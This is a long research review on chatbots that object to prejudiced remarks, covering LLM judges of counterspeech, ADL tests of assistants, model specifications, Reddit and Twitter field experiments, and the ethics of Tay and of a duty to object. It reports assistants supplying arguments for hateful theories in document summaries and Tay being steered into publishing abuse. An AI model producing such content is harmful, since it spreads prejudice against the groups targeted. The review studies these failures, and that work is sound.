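A developer who wants to improve a chatbot's objections needs someone to judge which ones are good. Experts are expensive, and reading hate speech all day is hard on them, so a developer might use another model as the judge. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tests how closely 12 models agree with experts. It uses 1,400 replies written by people, which experts on hate speech had scored for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and "suitableness", meaning whether someone could use the reply without editing it.

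The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 60% of replies and would have agreed on 50% by chance, κ is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

When the models scored single replies, the best κ was 0.19, for coherence, using a version of κ that counts near misses as partial agreement. When they chose the better of two replies to the same message, or called a tie, the best κ was 0.25. Deriving that choice from a model's separate scores raised the best κ to 0.35. Agreement was about zero on suitableness, the measure closest to what a developer wants to know. Longer instructions and worked examples did not consistently improve agreement.

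Part of the problem was that the models and the experts used the scales differently. Some models gave nearly every reply the lowest score, which makes κ zero automatically. Others ranked the replies roughly as the experts did but gave different scores, with rank correlations of up to 0.43. The experts were also severe, giving half of the replies the lowest mark for suitability and only 11% the highest. These replies were the collection's reference answers, so a model could reasonably rate them more generously.

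The models agreed with one another much better than with the experts. OLMo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B reached a κ of 0.75 on which of two replies was more suitable, while OLMo's agreement with the experts was around zero. A developer who checked one model judge against another would therefore overestimate how well it matched expert judgment. If the developer then used those judges as a reward model, training would move the chatbot towards replies that both judges rate more highly, whether or not an expert saw any improvement.

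All 12 models were open-weight, and most were from 2024. Alali and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's scores tracked experts' scores much more closely than open models' scores did. Current assistants may well be better judges, but a developer would need to compare their scores with experts' before relying on them.

### Tests of current assistants

ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) is the broadest independent test of whether assistants challenge hateful claims, though it focuses on antisemitism. Researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six assistants between August and October 2025. The claims fell into three categories: "anti-Jewish" (such as Holocaust denial), "anti-Zionist", and "extremist" (conspiracy theories from across the political spectrum). The researchers tested each category in five formats, for a total of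 15 tests: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, requests to summarise a document, and images to interpret.

Human and AI evaluators scored the replies on whether the model managed to "detect and educate against harmful or false theories", according to the method quoted in Gizmodo's report on the index. ADL's Daniel Kelley told JNS, for *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, that a model scored higher if it refused and explained why, and lower if it complied. The index therefore rewards objections, but it also rewards refusals that give a reason, and an avoidance design could produce those.

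Of the six models ADL tested, Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 80 points out of 100, followed by GPT-5 with 57, and Grok came last with 21. Jewish Insider (2026) quotes replies in which Claude called statements antisemitic conspiracy theories and "historically inaccurate", both naming the prejudice and correcting the facts. The models were better at rejecting old tropes, such as the claim that Jews control the media, than anti-Zionist claims, and they did worst on extremist material. ADL's researchers don't know why some models did better than others.

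The format made a large difference. On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, where some models supplied arguments for a hateful theory without any warning or counterargument. Grok had a perfect survey score on anti-Jewish claims and a nearly perfect one on anti-Zionist claims, but scored zero on five of the 15 tests. A model can thus reject a prejudiced statement when asked for its opinion and still help spread it when the same claim is part of a task.

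In an earlier ADL test, from March 2025, models rated statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". According to Jewish News' *Leading AI tools show antisemitic and anti-Israel bias, ADL finds*, Meta objected that people usually ask open-ended questions that leave room for nuance. That was a fair criticism of the method, and the new index also tested open-ended prompts, but the models did worse when they had more room to answer.

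A more serious difficulty is that ADL's definition of antisemitism includes anti-Zionism. ADL's Morgan Clark told Adler, in *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism*, that the researchers sometimes replaced "Jews" with "Zionists" in statements such as "The Jews caused 9/11". That swap plainly disguises the same conspiracy theory, but opposition to Zionism can also be a political position, and Gizmodo's reporter pointed out that antisemitism and anti-Zionism are different. Readers who agree with the reporter will find the anti-Jewish scores more informative than the overall ones.

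ADL labels the index a "Beta" and warns that models change. By December 2026, all the companies at the top of the ranking had released newer ones. ADL's follow-up study in Persian, done during the war with Iran, used eight prompts to collect 800 replies from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Jerusalem Post reported that every assistant rejected antisemitic claims less effectively in Persian than in English. Nearly all the English answers to one prompt acknowledged that Iran spreads antisemitism, while the Persian ones softened the point or avoided it. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links to sources in English and none in Persian. Several prompts mixed prejudice with disputed questions about the war, so some of the gap may reflect different political sources in the two languages. That can't explain the failure to recognise "Jewlike" as an insult.

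### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, contained two defaults that can conflict in a countering design. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists them as "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". A chatbot follows the first when it tells the landlord the remark is unfair, but it breaks the second if it keeps arguing.

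The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on intellectual freedom, the idea that people should be able to explore and debate controversial subjects. Its rules include "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" and "Don't engage in abuse", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. Both rules limit what the model itself writes. The rule against abuse is a default that users can override by asking the model for a roast, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

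In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model that when a request is ambiguous it "should assume best intentions and shouldn't judge the user or developer". In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and starting with the ethical questions counts as a violation. Applied to prejudice, this suggests that a landlord who asks for a standard tenancy agreement should get one without moralising about discrimination. The guidance doesn't settle what the model should do if the landlord adds that immigrants wreck flats, because that remark is neither ambiguous nor a request.

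Another rule restricts how the model may object. OpenAI forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, but allows general arguments for a broad audience. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should decline to tailor its persuasion to him and instead give him general arguments and relevant information. Views on immigration are often political, so a chatbot designed to counter prejudice could break the rule by working out which appeal would move this particular landlord. It would not break the rule by giving everyone the same three replies.

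OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This applies to prejudiced language because a remark like the landlord's usually depends on such a premise. By correcting the premise, the model can disagree with the claim without judging the person.

In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. The constitution relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. In it, Anthropic warns Claude against lecturing or moralising when nobody asked, and against assuming bad intent on little evidence. Anthropic also wants Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions and to largely keep its own opinions on them to itself. But it rules out false balance where the evidence is clear, and wants Claude to be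 "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". A vague, friendly answer to the landlord that left the false generalisation uncorrected would not meet that standard.

Both companies therefore allow a chatbot to object but discourage it from lecturing. A model that followed either document would probably correct the claim about immigrants in a sentence or two and then help with what the user needed. Neither document fits ADL's scoring perfectly. ADL marks a model down for summarising a hateful document without a warning, even if the user only wanted to know what was in it. OpenAI's tobacco example suggests the opposite approach. A propaganda researcher might find a warning in every summary tiresome, but a pupil who came across the document by chance might need one.

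### Ending the conversation

Some assistants can also stop talking to an abusive user. Zo did so in 2018 with a parting insult, and by 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot was ending conversations more politely. In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end chats in its consumer apps. The company presented this partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare that abuse could harm, which it considers unresolved.

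Claude is supposed to end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect a persistently abusive user have failed. It is not supposed to end a chat when someone may be in immediate danger of harming themselves or others. A single remark about immigrants falls far short of persistent abuse, and Anthropic expected almost no users to encounter the feature, even when discussing highly controversial subjects.

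The user can't send more messages in the closed chat but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message to redirect the conversation. As a punishment, this is very mild. It does have a technical benefit, since a new chat starts without the earlier abuse in its context. But if the developer retrains on conversations, someone has to filter the closed chat's abuse out of the logs.

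## What objecting does to users and bystanders

An objection may change how the user behaves afterwards, and in a public thread it may also influence bystanders. In the most relevant field test so far, chatbots on Reddit talked to people who had recently posted toxic comments.

### Talking to toxic users on Reddit

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in seven Reddit communities, which had between 464,000 and 37 million members and covered subjects such as cute animals, social skills and India. To qualify for an invitation, a person had to have posted a comment that moderators or their software removed and that Google's Perspective tool scored as toxic. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers sent 7,393 invitations, and 893 people agreed to take part without payment. Software randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot and 340 to a control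 group with no chatbot.

The control group matters because people who agree to discuss their behaviour may already want to improve it. If Foote and colleagues had compared these people with those who ignored the invitation, a chatbot with no effect might have looked effective.

The experiment had two waves. In the first, the invitation mentioned the toxic comment, and the chatbot began by quoting it and asking, "Why do you think you wrote that?" One version then explained why the comment was inappropriate, another told stories about the harm toxic comments do, and a third appealed to the community's rules and norms. Many users became defensive or found the chatbot condescending.

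For the second wave, the researchers told the chatbot to be casual and to avoid dwelling on the comment. People were invited to talk about how they interacted on Reddit. The chatbot opened by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of.

| | Confronting the comment (first wave) | Open questions (second wave) |
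|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| People who agreed | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
| People assigned to a chatbot | 305 | 248 |
| Hostile conversations | 29% | 11% |
| Reflective conversations | 12% | 34% |

Foote and colleagues called a conversation hostile if the user swore at the chatbot, dismissed it or tried to manipulate it. In a reflective conversation, the user examined their own behaviour, though not always with regret. One user said they enjoyed venting from the safety of a keyboard. The percentages leave out people who never answered the chatbot's opening question.

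People were less than half as likely to accept the invitation with the open questions. If everyone who accepted had gone on to talk, 1,000 invitations would have led to about 24 reflective and 58 hostile conversations in the first wave, and about 31 reflective and 10 hostile ones in the second. The gentler approach therefore mainly avoided hostility and produced only a few more reflective conversations.

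Some of the improvement may have come from differences in who took part rather than from what the chatbot said. The researchers randomised people within each of the two waves but not between them, and a blunt invitation may attract people who want to argue about the removal. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 during the experiment may also have contributed.

The median conversation had three messages from each side. In one conversation, a user defended a removed comment by insulting the other person's intelligence and nationality. The chatbot replied that name-calling was unproductive and offered to suggest better ways to make the point, and the user eagerly accepted. A developer who read only that transcript would probably conclude that objecting works.

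### Behaviour in the following month

Foote and colleagues compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They measured average toxicity, the share of toxic comments and how much people posted. They also recorded whether moderators removed another comment and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to any of these measures, either individually or when all those in a wave were analyzed together.

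The results rule out a large improvement but not a small one. In the first wave, talking to a chatbot changed the chance of having another comment removed by an estimated −2.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −13.2 to +8.4). In the second wave, the estimate was +0.2 points (−8.0 to +8.5). For average toxicity, the second wave's interval ranged from a fall of about 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's results vary) to a rise of 0.22. The best-known experiment with human counterspeech on Twitter found an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations on later xenophobic posts, and the Reddit experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

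Foote and colleagues suggest several reasons why encouraging conversations didn't lead to better behaviour. Participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Others may have been sincere but failed to follow through. Many already knew that their comments were toxic, so they learned little from being told why. People may also have improved in ways the researchers didn't measure, for example by writing kind comments more often. Some may have improved while others got worse, but this is less likely because neither reflective nor hostile conversations predicted a change in behaviour.

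The researchers find it "compelling" that the people who had good conversations rarely posted toxic comments anyway, and so had little room to improve. They found that people with a more toxic record were more likely to have hostile conversations, but this is weak support. A person's earlier behaviour and their community together explained less than 5% of the variation in hostility, and earlier toxicity did not significantly predict reflection. Many participants also had plenty of room to improve. The researchers estimated that people in the control group had about a 70% chance of having another comment removed within four weeks in the first wave, and a 58% chance in the second. Some of those removals may have been unrelated to toxicity, but the figures suggest that for many participants the first removed comment was not an isolated lapse.

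The chatbots used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models, and were given only the removed comment, not the argument around it. Participants often complained that the chatbot lacked the context to judge what they had written. A current assistant could read the whole thread and give a more specific answer. But nothing in the experiment suggests that a better model would have been enough. Among first-wave participants who talked to a chatbot, the change in average toxicity was worse with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. That comparison is weak, because people used the two models at different times and a later version of GPT-4 showed no such difference.

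The results also apply more to toxic language than to prejudice. In a random sample of ten comments that led to invitations, most were swearing or personal insults, and only one, which abused somebody's "INDIAN parents", clearly involved nationality. Someone who calmly advises landlords not to rent to immigrants has a view to defend and may not have lost their temper.

A countering design also differs from the Reddit chatbots by not asking permission. It objects as soon as the user makes the remark, so its objections also reach the kind of people who ignored the Reddit invitation (88% of those invited). It also has to respond to a particular remark, which is closer to the first wave's approach than to the second's.

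### Public replies to hateful posts

Several experiments on Twitter, now X, tested a single public reply instead of a conversation. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,350 English-speaking users who had posted xenophobic or racist tweets. Using neutral-looking, human-controlled accounts, the researchers randomly assigned each user to receive a reply that encouraged empathy, a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, a humorous animal picture or no reply. One empathy reply read, "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this."

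Only empathy had a fairly consistent effect. Users assigned to the empathy condition were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet, and they posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. The research group, Immigration Policy Lab, describes the second result in *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* as about one-third fewer racist or xenophobic posts.

The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. If the replies had no effect, a drop in xenophobic tweets at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time (*p* = 0.056), or 11% after a correction for testing several outcomes. The same correction raises the *p*-value for deletions from 0.009 to 0.053. These users also posted about 92 fewer tweets of all kinds, and the share of their tweets that were xenophobic did not fall significantly, so some of them may simply have posted less for a while.

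A larger follow-up confirmed the effect on deletions but not on later posts. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, randomised replies to 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Some replies asked the sender to imagine the other group's position, some described that group's experiences, and some asked the sender to remember being attacked online. Together, these replies raised the deletion rate from 5.1% to 8.7%. Plain disapproval raised it to 6.6%, not a significant change. None of the replies significantly changed the share of people's tweets that were xenophobic over the next four weeks.

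Of the senders' 418 answers to the researchers' accounts, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the prejudice or attacked the account, and 225 were neutral. A chatbot that objects is therefore likely to get an argument far more often than an apology, at least from people who have already posted something xenophobic in public.

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether replies worked better when a language model tailored them to each person's post. They studied 2,664 users who had posted hateful content on X in June and July 2024. Some received a fixed message written by people, and others received a tailored reply from Llama 3. Both kinds of reply either encouraged empathy or warned of consequences. A control group received no reply. The researchers then tracked the users for two weeks.

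| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Average number of later hateful posts | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed message, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Fixed message, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored by Llama 3, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored by Llama 3, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The fixed warning worked best. Users who received it wrote about one fewer hateful post each than the control group, a significant difference. People who received Llama's empathetic reply were significantly less likely than the control group to delete their post. Llama's warnings led to more hateful posts than the fixed warnings did, and its empathetic replies led to more toxicity than the fixed empathetic ones. But compared with no reply, neither of Llama's strategies significantly increased hateful posts or toxicity. Of the 18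 main comparisons Bär and colleagues made, four passed the usual threshold for significance, none by a wide margin, and about one would be expected to pass by chance. The experiment is better evidence that tailored replies failed to help than that they did harm.

Empathy helped in Hangartner's experiment but failed in Bär's, whether a person or a model had written the message. Bär and colleagues suspect that the platform had become more hostile between the two experiments, so users expected fewer consequences. They also suggest that people recognised the tailored replies as AI-written and resented the artificial empathy, but this is a guess, since they didn't ask users whether they had noticed. The accounts in this and the two earlier experiments looked like those of ordinary people, so none of the three shows how users react to a chatbot that openly presents itself as one.

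Tailoring looks better when researchers ask people for their opinion of a reply, rather than measuring what hateful users do next, as Bär and colleagues did. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies that take account of the user's profile, the conversation and the community's norms can seem more persuasive than generic ones.

### AI dialogues that change attitudes

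Longer conversations with AI have changed what people say they believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Rabb and colleagues (2025) found that short AI dialogues also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. This is especially relevant to a countering design because the chatbot argued against a prejudiced claim.

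There is less evidence on prejudice itself. *GroupEnvoy* (2026), which introduces a chatbot that speaks for another social group, cites an experiment in Afghanistan in which an AI facilitator took part in live discussions between people from different ethnic groups. This significantly reduced their prejudice and their anxiety about one another. But the participants were also talking to members of the other group, which a chatbot that objects to a remark in a private conversation can't offer.

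Research on political hostility suggests which kinds of reply might work. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) compares chatbots that represented the opposing political side with chatbots that talked about cats and dogs. The political chatbots made people feel warmer towards the other side. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini rate 4,012 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Across three studies, the political chatbots averaged 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes, compared with 1.33 for the cats-and-dogs chatbots. In one study, the cats-and-dogs chatbot was rated slightly more empathetic than the political one and about equally friendly.

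These ratings suggest that the content of the conversations mattered more than a pleasant manner. But a model produced the ratings, and Alali and colleagues found that open models' ratings of counterspeech agreed poorly with experts'. If content also matters more than manner in conversations about prejudice, a landlord who distrusts immigrants might learn more from a concrete account of an immigrant tenant who doesn't fit the stereotype than from another friendly sentence.

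*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes a two-session experiment in which 527 people in the United States discussed politics with an AI. Dialogues that agreed with participants' attitudes reduced polarisation more than dialogues that opposed them, at least immediately afterwards. An objection contradicts what the user has just said, so it may also be less effective.

### Why attitude and behaviour studies disagree

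The dialogue experiments measured attitudes, while the Reddit experiment measured behaviour. People in attitude studies usually report their own beliefs, often just after a conversation whose purpose is easy to guess. Some may report more change than they feel. Others may sincerely intend to behave better but not do so, which is known as the intention–behaviour gap. For example, someone can think better of immigrants after a conversation and still insult one in an argument the following week.

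The two kinds of study also recruit different people. Most attitude studies pay volunteers, which gives them a reason to read a long reply and answer it politely. The Reddit participants weren't paid, and moderators had just removed something they wrote. This difference can't explain why the Reddit chatbots did no better than the control group, because everyone in both groups had agreed to talk. But it may explain why a typical conversation had only three messages from each side.

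How well persuasion works may depend most on what the chatbot is trying to change. A conspiracy theory contains factual claims, and a chatbot can offer evidence against each. Toxic comments often come from anger, habit or a belief that the other person deserved it. Prejudice can be of either kind. The belief that immigrants wreck flats is partly a claim about facts, so evidence may weaken it much as it can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory, but a slur typed in a rage contains little to refute.

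Short conversations between people can reduce prejudice for months. Foote and colleagues cite field experiments by Broockman and Kalla in which canvassers achieved this by talking with people without judging them and exchanging personal stories. Hearing about the experience of somebody from the group concerned mattered most. A chatbot has no such experience of its own, and the Reddit chatbot that told stories often came across as condescending.

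Differences in measurement could also hide a real effect. A person's posts vary greatly from month to month with the news, their mood and who they run into, so a modest change in attitude is hard to detect in them. Foote and colleagues recommend adding surveys to future field experiments. Surveying the same people would show whether those who kept posting as before had improved their attitudes without changing their behavior, or had never been persuaded.

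### How bystanders react

Many people who read a hateful post never reply to it, but an objection may influence them even if it doesn't persuade the post's writer. This matters more for chatbots that reply in public, as Grok does on X, than for those that talk with users in private.

Some of the best evidence comes from human counterspeech. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, xenophobic tweets received an average of 0.91 likes after a reply that encouraged a change of perspective, compared with 1.98 after no reply (*p* = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction). Deletions account for some of the fall, because the researchers counted a deleted tweet as having no likes. But the deletion rate was only 3.6 percentage points higher than with no reply, so deletions could explain a halving of likes only if the deleted tweets had been unusually popular. Retweets also fell, though not significantly.

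*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyses more than 130,000 conversations on German Twitter over four years, beginning in 2015. Straightforward opinions without insults were followed by the least hate and toxicity, even when they contained no facts. "I think that's unfair to immigrants" would be an example. The study was observational, so people may have stated plain opinions mainly in discussions that were already calmer.

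In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot affects bystanders. They built a copy of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and recruited 52 people aged 18 to 27 who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent about it. Each participant read eight real hateful posts about gender, race, region or occupation. After each one, they saw a reply that GPT-5 had written for "Civilbot", an account labelled as belonging to the platform.

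Each reply was a question or a statement, had a friendly or sharp tone, and appealed to reason or emotion. Every participant saw all eight combinations. Participants rated their confidence and willingness to respond before and after each reply, and judged the reply itself afterwards.

Participants found Civilbot moderately credible (3.33 out of 5) but rated the strength of its reasons only 2.84. Replies that appealed to reason scored significantly better than emotional ones, especially when the tone was friendly. Several participants found emotional support from a machine hollow. One said it made no difference whom a robot claimed to stand with, because it was "just typing words". Hangartner and colleagues had found empathy to be the most promising strategy, but their replies seemed to come from a person and were addressed to whoever had posted the hateful tweet. Empathy may work less well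 when the speaker is openly a chatbot, or when the audience already disagrees with the post.

Participants' confidence and willingness to respond rose only slightly, and none of the three choices made a significant difference to either measure. Interviews suggest that reactions varied more than the small average increase indicates. Some people found arguments in Civilbot's replies that they could use themselves. One said the reply to a post calling Koreans stingy was a reminder not to generalise and brought counterexamples to mind. Others felt that Civilbot had already said what was needed, so they pressed "like" and moved on. A bad reply provoked some participants into writing a better one, but it discouraged others, who concluded that if an AI couldn't answer the post, they couldn't either.

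A chatbot that objects well could therefore disappoint a developer who wants more people to speak up. Wang and colleagues note that participants still valued Civilbot as a sign that other people rejected the hateful post. Two participants said that a hateful comment had made them angry at Koreans and that Civilbot's reply calmed them down.

Participants didn't want the chatbot, Civilbot, to object to everything. When a post was only mildly prejudiced, some felt Civilbot was attacking its author. When a post was extremely abusive, many thought the platform should remove it, since a reply might only draw attention to it. They thought replies were most useful on popular posts likely to set the tone of a discussion. Their own replies to the hateful posts tended to be sharper than they wanted Civilbot's to be, and some were uneasy about a machine attacking a person.

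The experiment can't show how much Civilbot changed the participants, because they all saw its replies and no comparison group read the hateful posts alone. Answering the same questions twice can by itself shift the answers slightly. Most participants were students who already opposed hate speech, so the results are weak evidence about readers who are undecided or half agree with the post.

### Abuse aimed at the chatbot

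Users also insult chatbots themselves, and for years designers had voice assistants respond with evasions or jokes. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) had crowdworkers judge how appropriately existing systems responded to verbal abuse. Polite refusals scored well with everyone. Opinions of other strategies depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. The crowdworkers judged conversations they hadn't taken part in, so their ratings don't show whether a polite refusal makes an abusive user stop.

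In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) assigned 98 participants to insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants in turn. One assistant avoided the subject, one responded with empathy, and one retaliated. Participants felt less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic assistant than after talking to the other two. Guilt may discourage further abuse, but the participants were abusive because the researchers had asked them to be, and the experiment did not measure their later behavior.

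*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) compared replies to real users who were offensive to a chatbot in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams. The chatbot avoided the remark, asked why the user had said it, responded with empathy or objected. In some versions, it also suggested a new topic or used the user's name. The researchers then checked whether the user was offensive again later in the conversation.

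Empathetic replies worked better than generic avoidance or objections, in line with the laboratory results. Changing the subject also helped, almost regardless of what else the chatbot said, and so did using the person's name. When the chatbot used the kind of avoidance that commercial assistants used, 92% of users offended again. The best combination of strategies cut this to 43%. This effect is much larger than any in the Reddit or Twitter experiments, but it covers only the rest of one conversation, and these users may have been just as abusive the next day.

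The Reddit experiment adds some evidence from language models, which can compose a reply to each insult. About a fifth of the conversations included hostility towards the chatbot, and it stayed calm throughout. According to Foote and colleagues, this sometimes led to a more constructive conversation, and in many other cases the user gave up. They suggest that people who are abusive to get a reaction soon lose interest in a chatbot that never gets angry. The experiment had no irritable chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much the calm tone contributed.

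A response that works for insults to the chatbot may not work for prejudice against other people. When someone swears at an assistant, changing the subject may be enough. If a landlord says that immigrants wreck flats and the chatbot changes the subject to football, the landlord may well not repeat the remark. That would count as a success under the Alexa Prize measure, even though the chatbot never disagreed and the landlord might still turn away the next immigrant who applied.

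## The ethics of learning from, ignoring or correcting users

Experiments can show whether a chatbot's objection changes what a user does next, but they can't settle whether the chatbot ought to object, whose views it should learn from, or who is to blame when it learns to insult people.

### Who is to blame when a chatbot turns abusive

Software that learns from the public keeps changing after its release, so its developers can't be sure what it will do, or trace its faults to the code as easily as they usually can with ordinary software. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that this makes developers more responsible, adapting a legal maxim to say that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". On this view, Microsoft was at fault over Tay even if nobody could have predicted the particular attack, because it should have expected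 some unpleasant surprise and limited the damage in advance.

The strongest objection to this standard is that it could condemn almost any chatbot that learns. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, has some sympathy for designers. Nobody can program every rule of politeness, because the rules depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time. Restricting what a chatbot learns may also keep it from learning good things. But Scherer expects the law to give developers some duty to guard their chatbots against corruption, because blaming the users who taught them works badly. It may be impossible to find out who taught the system what. Thousands of people may each have contributed a little, and some may not have known that software was learning from them.

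Miller and colleagues want a controlled start with volunteers rather than a ban, along with outside review like that for university experiments on people, openness about what the developers don't know, and more testing and filtering than other software gets. They say staff monitoring Tay could have kept every offensive tweet from the public. Tay tweeted far too fast for that, so such monitoring would require a much smaller or slower launch.

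In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) read 1,000 tweets about the chatbot Tay, each from a different user. Some people saw Tay as a victim of human nastiness, and others saw it as a sign that technology was out of control. Neff and Nagy think both views are too simple. They propose "symbiotic agency", meaning that what a chatbot does comes from its code, its users and what those users imagine it to be. They point out that Xiaoice, a chatbot with functionally similar code, had behaved well in China.

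This is a reasonable account of causes, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame, because several parties can contribute to a harm without deserving equal criticism. The chatbot itself probably deserves none. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) argues that responsibility requires agency and rationality, so it can't fall directly on a bot.

Blaming one party also doesn't have to mean blaming another less. The users who deliberately dictated Holocaust denial to Tay are fully to blame for it, but that doesn't excuse Microsoft for giving them a command that would publish their words. Sinders (2016) observes in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that people always try to break a new bot, so a bot that users can teach to be racist has a design flaw. Twitter seems less to blame, because Microsoft chose to launch there despite the platform's well-known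 harassment problem, which Sinders treats as a further reason to blame Microsoft. Grok and X had the same owner, so the chatbot's developer and the platform could not pass the blame to each other.

Microsoft's handling of Tay falls short even by the standards of 2016, though it would be unfair to judge the company by what people learned from Tay. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) says that the state of the art was already better and that Microsoft should have known it, but credits the company with taking responsibility for the mistake.

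Later evidence changes the nature of Microsoft's fault. If users dictated most of Tay's worst tweets, the unpredictability of learning software explains little, because an ordinary tester could have found a command that repeats anything. Microsoft's mistake then looks more mundane and harder to excuse. Miller and colleagues' general argument survives, but Tay is no longer a good example of it. Lee Luda is a better one, because the people whose private messages it reused had done nothing wrong, so the company alone was responsible. Since Tay, no developer can plausibly say that hostile users were unforeseeable.

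### The case for objecting

Lackey (2018) argues in *The Duty to Object* that people sometimes have a duty to object to what others say. Lackey defines an objection as an assertion meant to correct the record. The duty is partly moral, because remarks can harm people, and partly epistemic, because we owe others some help in avoiding false beliefs. An objection can fulfil the duty even if it is very unlikely to persuade anyone.

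If that is right, the disappointing results on Reddit don't remove the duty. But Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023), in *Counterspeech*, think that who should object depends heavily on whether objecting works. They cite Jeffrey Howard, who asks what could justify obliging people to do something that will almost certainly fail. The disagreement is partly about what an objection is for. An objection meant only to record dissent succeeds as soon as somebody makes it, but one meant to stop landlords from turning immigrants away succeeds only if it changes what landlords do.

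Unlike the duty to keep a promise, the duty to object is more pressing when nobody else has objected. It also grows with the objector's power. In support, Lackey cites an experiment by Kevin Munger, who used Twitter bots to rebuke people for racist harassment. Users significantly reduced their racist slurs when the rebuke came from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers.

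A chatbot seems well placed to object to prejudice in a private chat, because nobody else is there to do so and the chatbot risks nothing. People may call a woman oversensitive if she contradicts a sexist remark, and an employee who corrects the boss may suffer for it. But the bots in Munger's experiment appeared to have the social standing of a popular white man, and a chatbot that says it is software may have little standing of that kind.

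Lackey thinks the duty to object, like the duty to give to charity, leaves people some choice about when to act, partly because correcting every falsehood would take all day. That reason doesn't apply to chatbots, which don't get tired. But Lackey also notes that people start to dismiss a colleague who raises 35 objections as a complainer, unlike 35 colleagues who raise one each. This concern does apply to chatbots, because someone who uses the same assistant every day hears all its objections from one source.

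Objecting is no longer optional in what Lackey calls an epistemic rescue, when a particular objection could prevent a particular error and only one speaker can make it. A landlord who asks for help wording a rejection to tomorrow's applicant because the applicant is an immigrant comes close to such a case, but one who grumbles about immigrants while asking for a paint colour does not.

### Silence and unspoken assumptions

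Silence can look like assent. *Silence and Objecting* (Lackey, 2018) discusses Sanford Goldberg's claim that people in a conversation may normally assume that someone who stays silent accepts what has been said. *Conversational silence reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) describes a more cautious later version of the claim, in which we may assume only that the silent person has not rejected what was said, unless something like oppression or distraction explains the silence. Lackey objects that Goldberg's approach starts from an idealised picture of conversation and neglects power, and that for many people objecting is a luxury.

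Chatbots nearly always reply with something, so the closest they come to silence is answering the rest of a message and ignoring the prejudiced part. An employee's silence about prejudice may reflect fear rather than agreement, but a chatbot has nobody to fear. Users may instead guess that the company has told the chatbot to avoid the subject, so a canned reply suggests agreement less strongly than cheerful help does.

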